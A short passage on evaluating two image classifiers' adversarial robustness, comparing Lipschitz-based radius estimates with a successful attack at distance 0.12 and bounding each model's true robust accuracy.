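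For model B's image, the largest norm found gives an estimated radius of 0.177, beyond the target, but an attack succeeds at 0.12. A margin of 1.0 can vanish within that distance only if the Lipschitz constant is at least 1.0/(√2 × 0.12), or 5.9, so the search missed points steeper than any it found. The mean Jacobian norm would have given a worse estimate. If that mean were 0.3, the same formula would give a radius of 2.4, twenty times the distance at which the attack succeeded.

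Over the whole test set, model A's true robust accuracy is between 62% and 68%, and model B's is between 0% and 70%. The evaluator can say that model B is more accurate on clean images and did slightly better against these attacks, but not that it is more robust. For new images from the same source, sampling error adds an uncertainty of about one percentage point either way to each measured figure.
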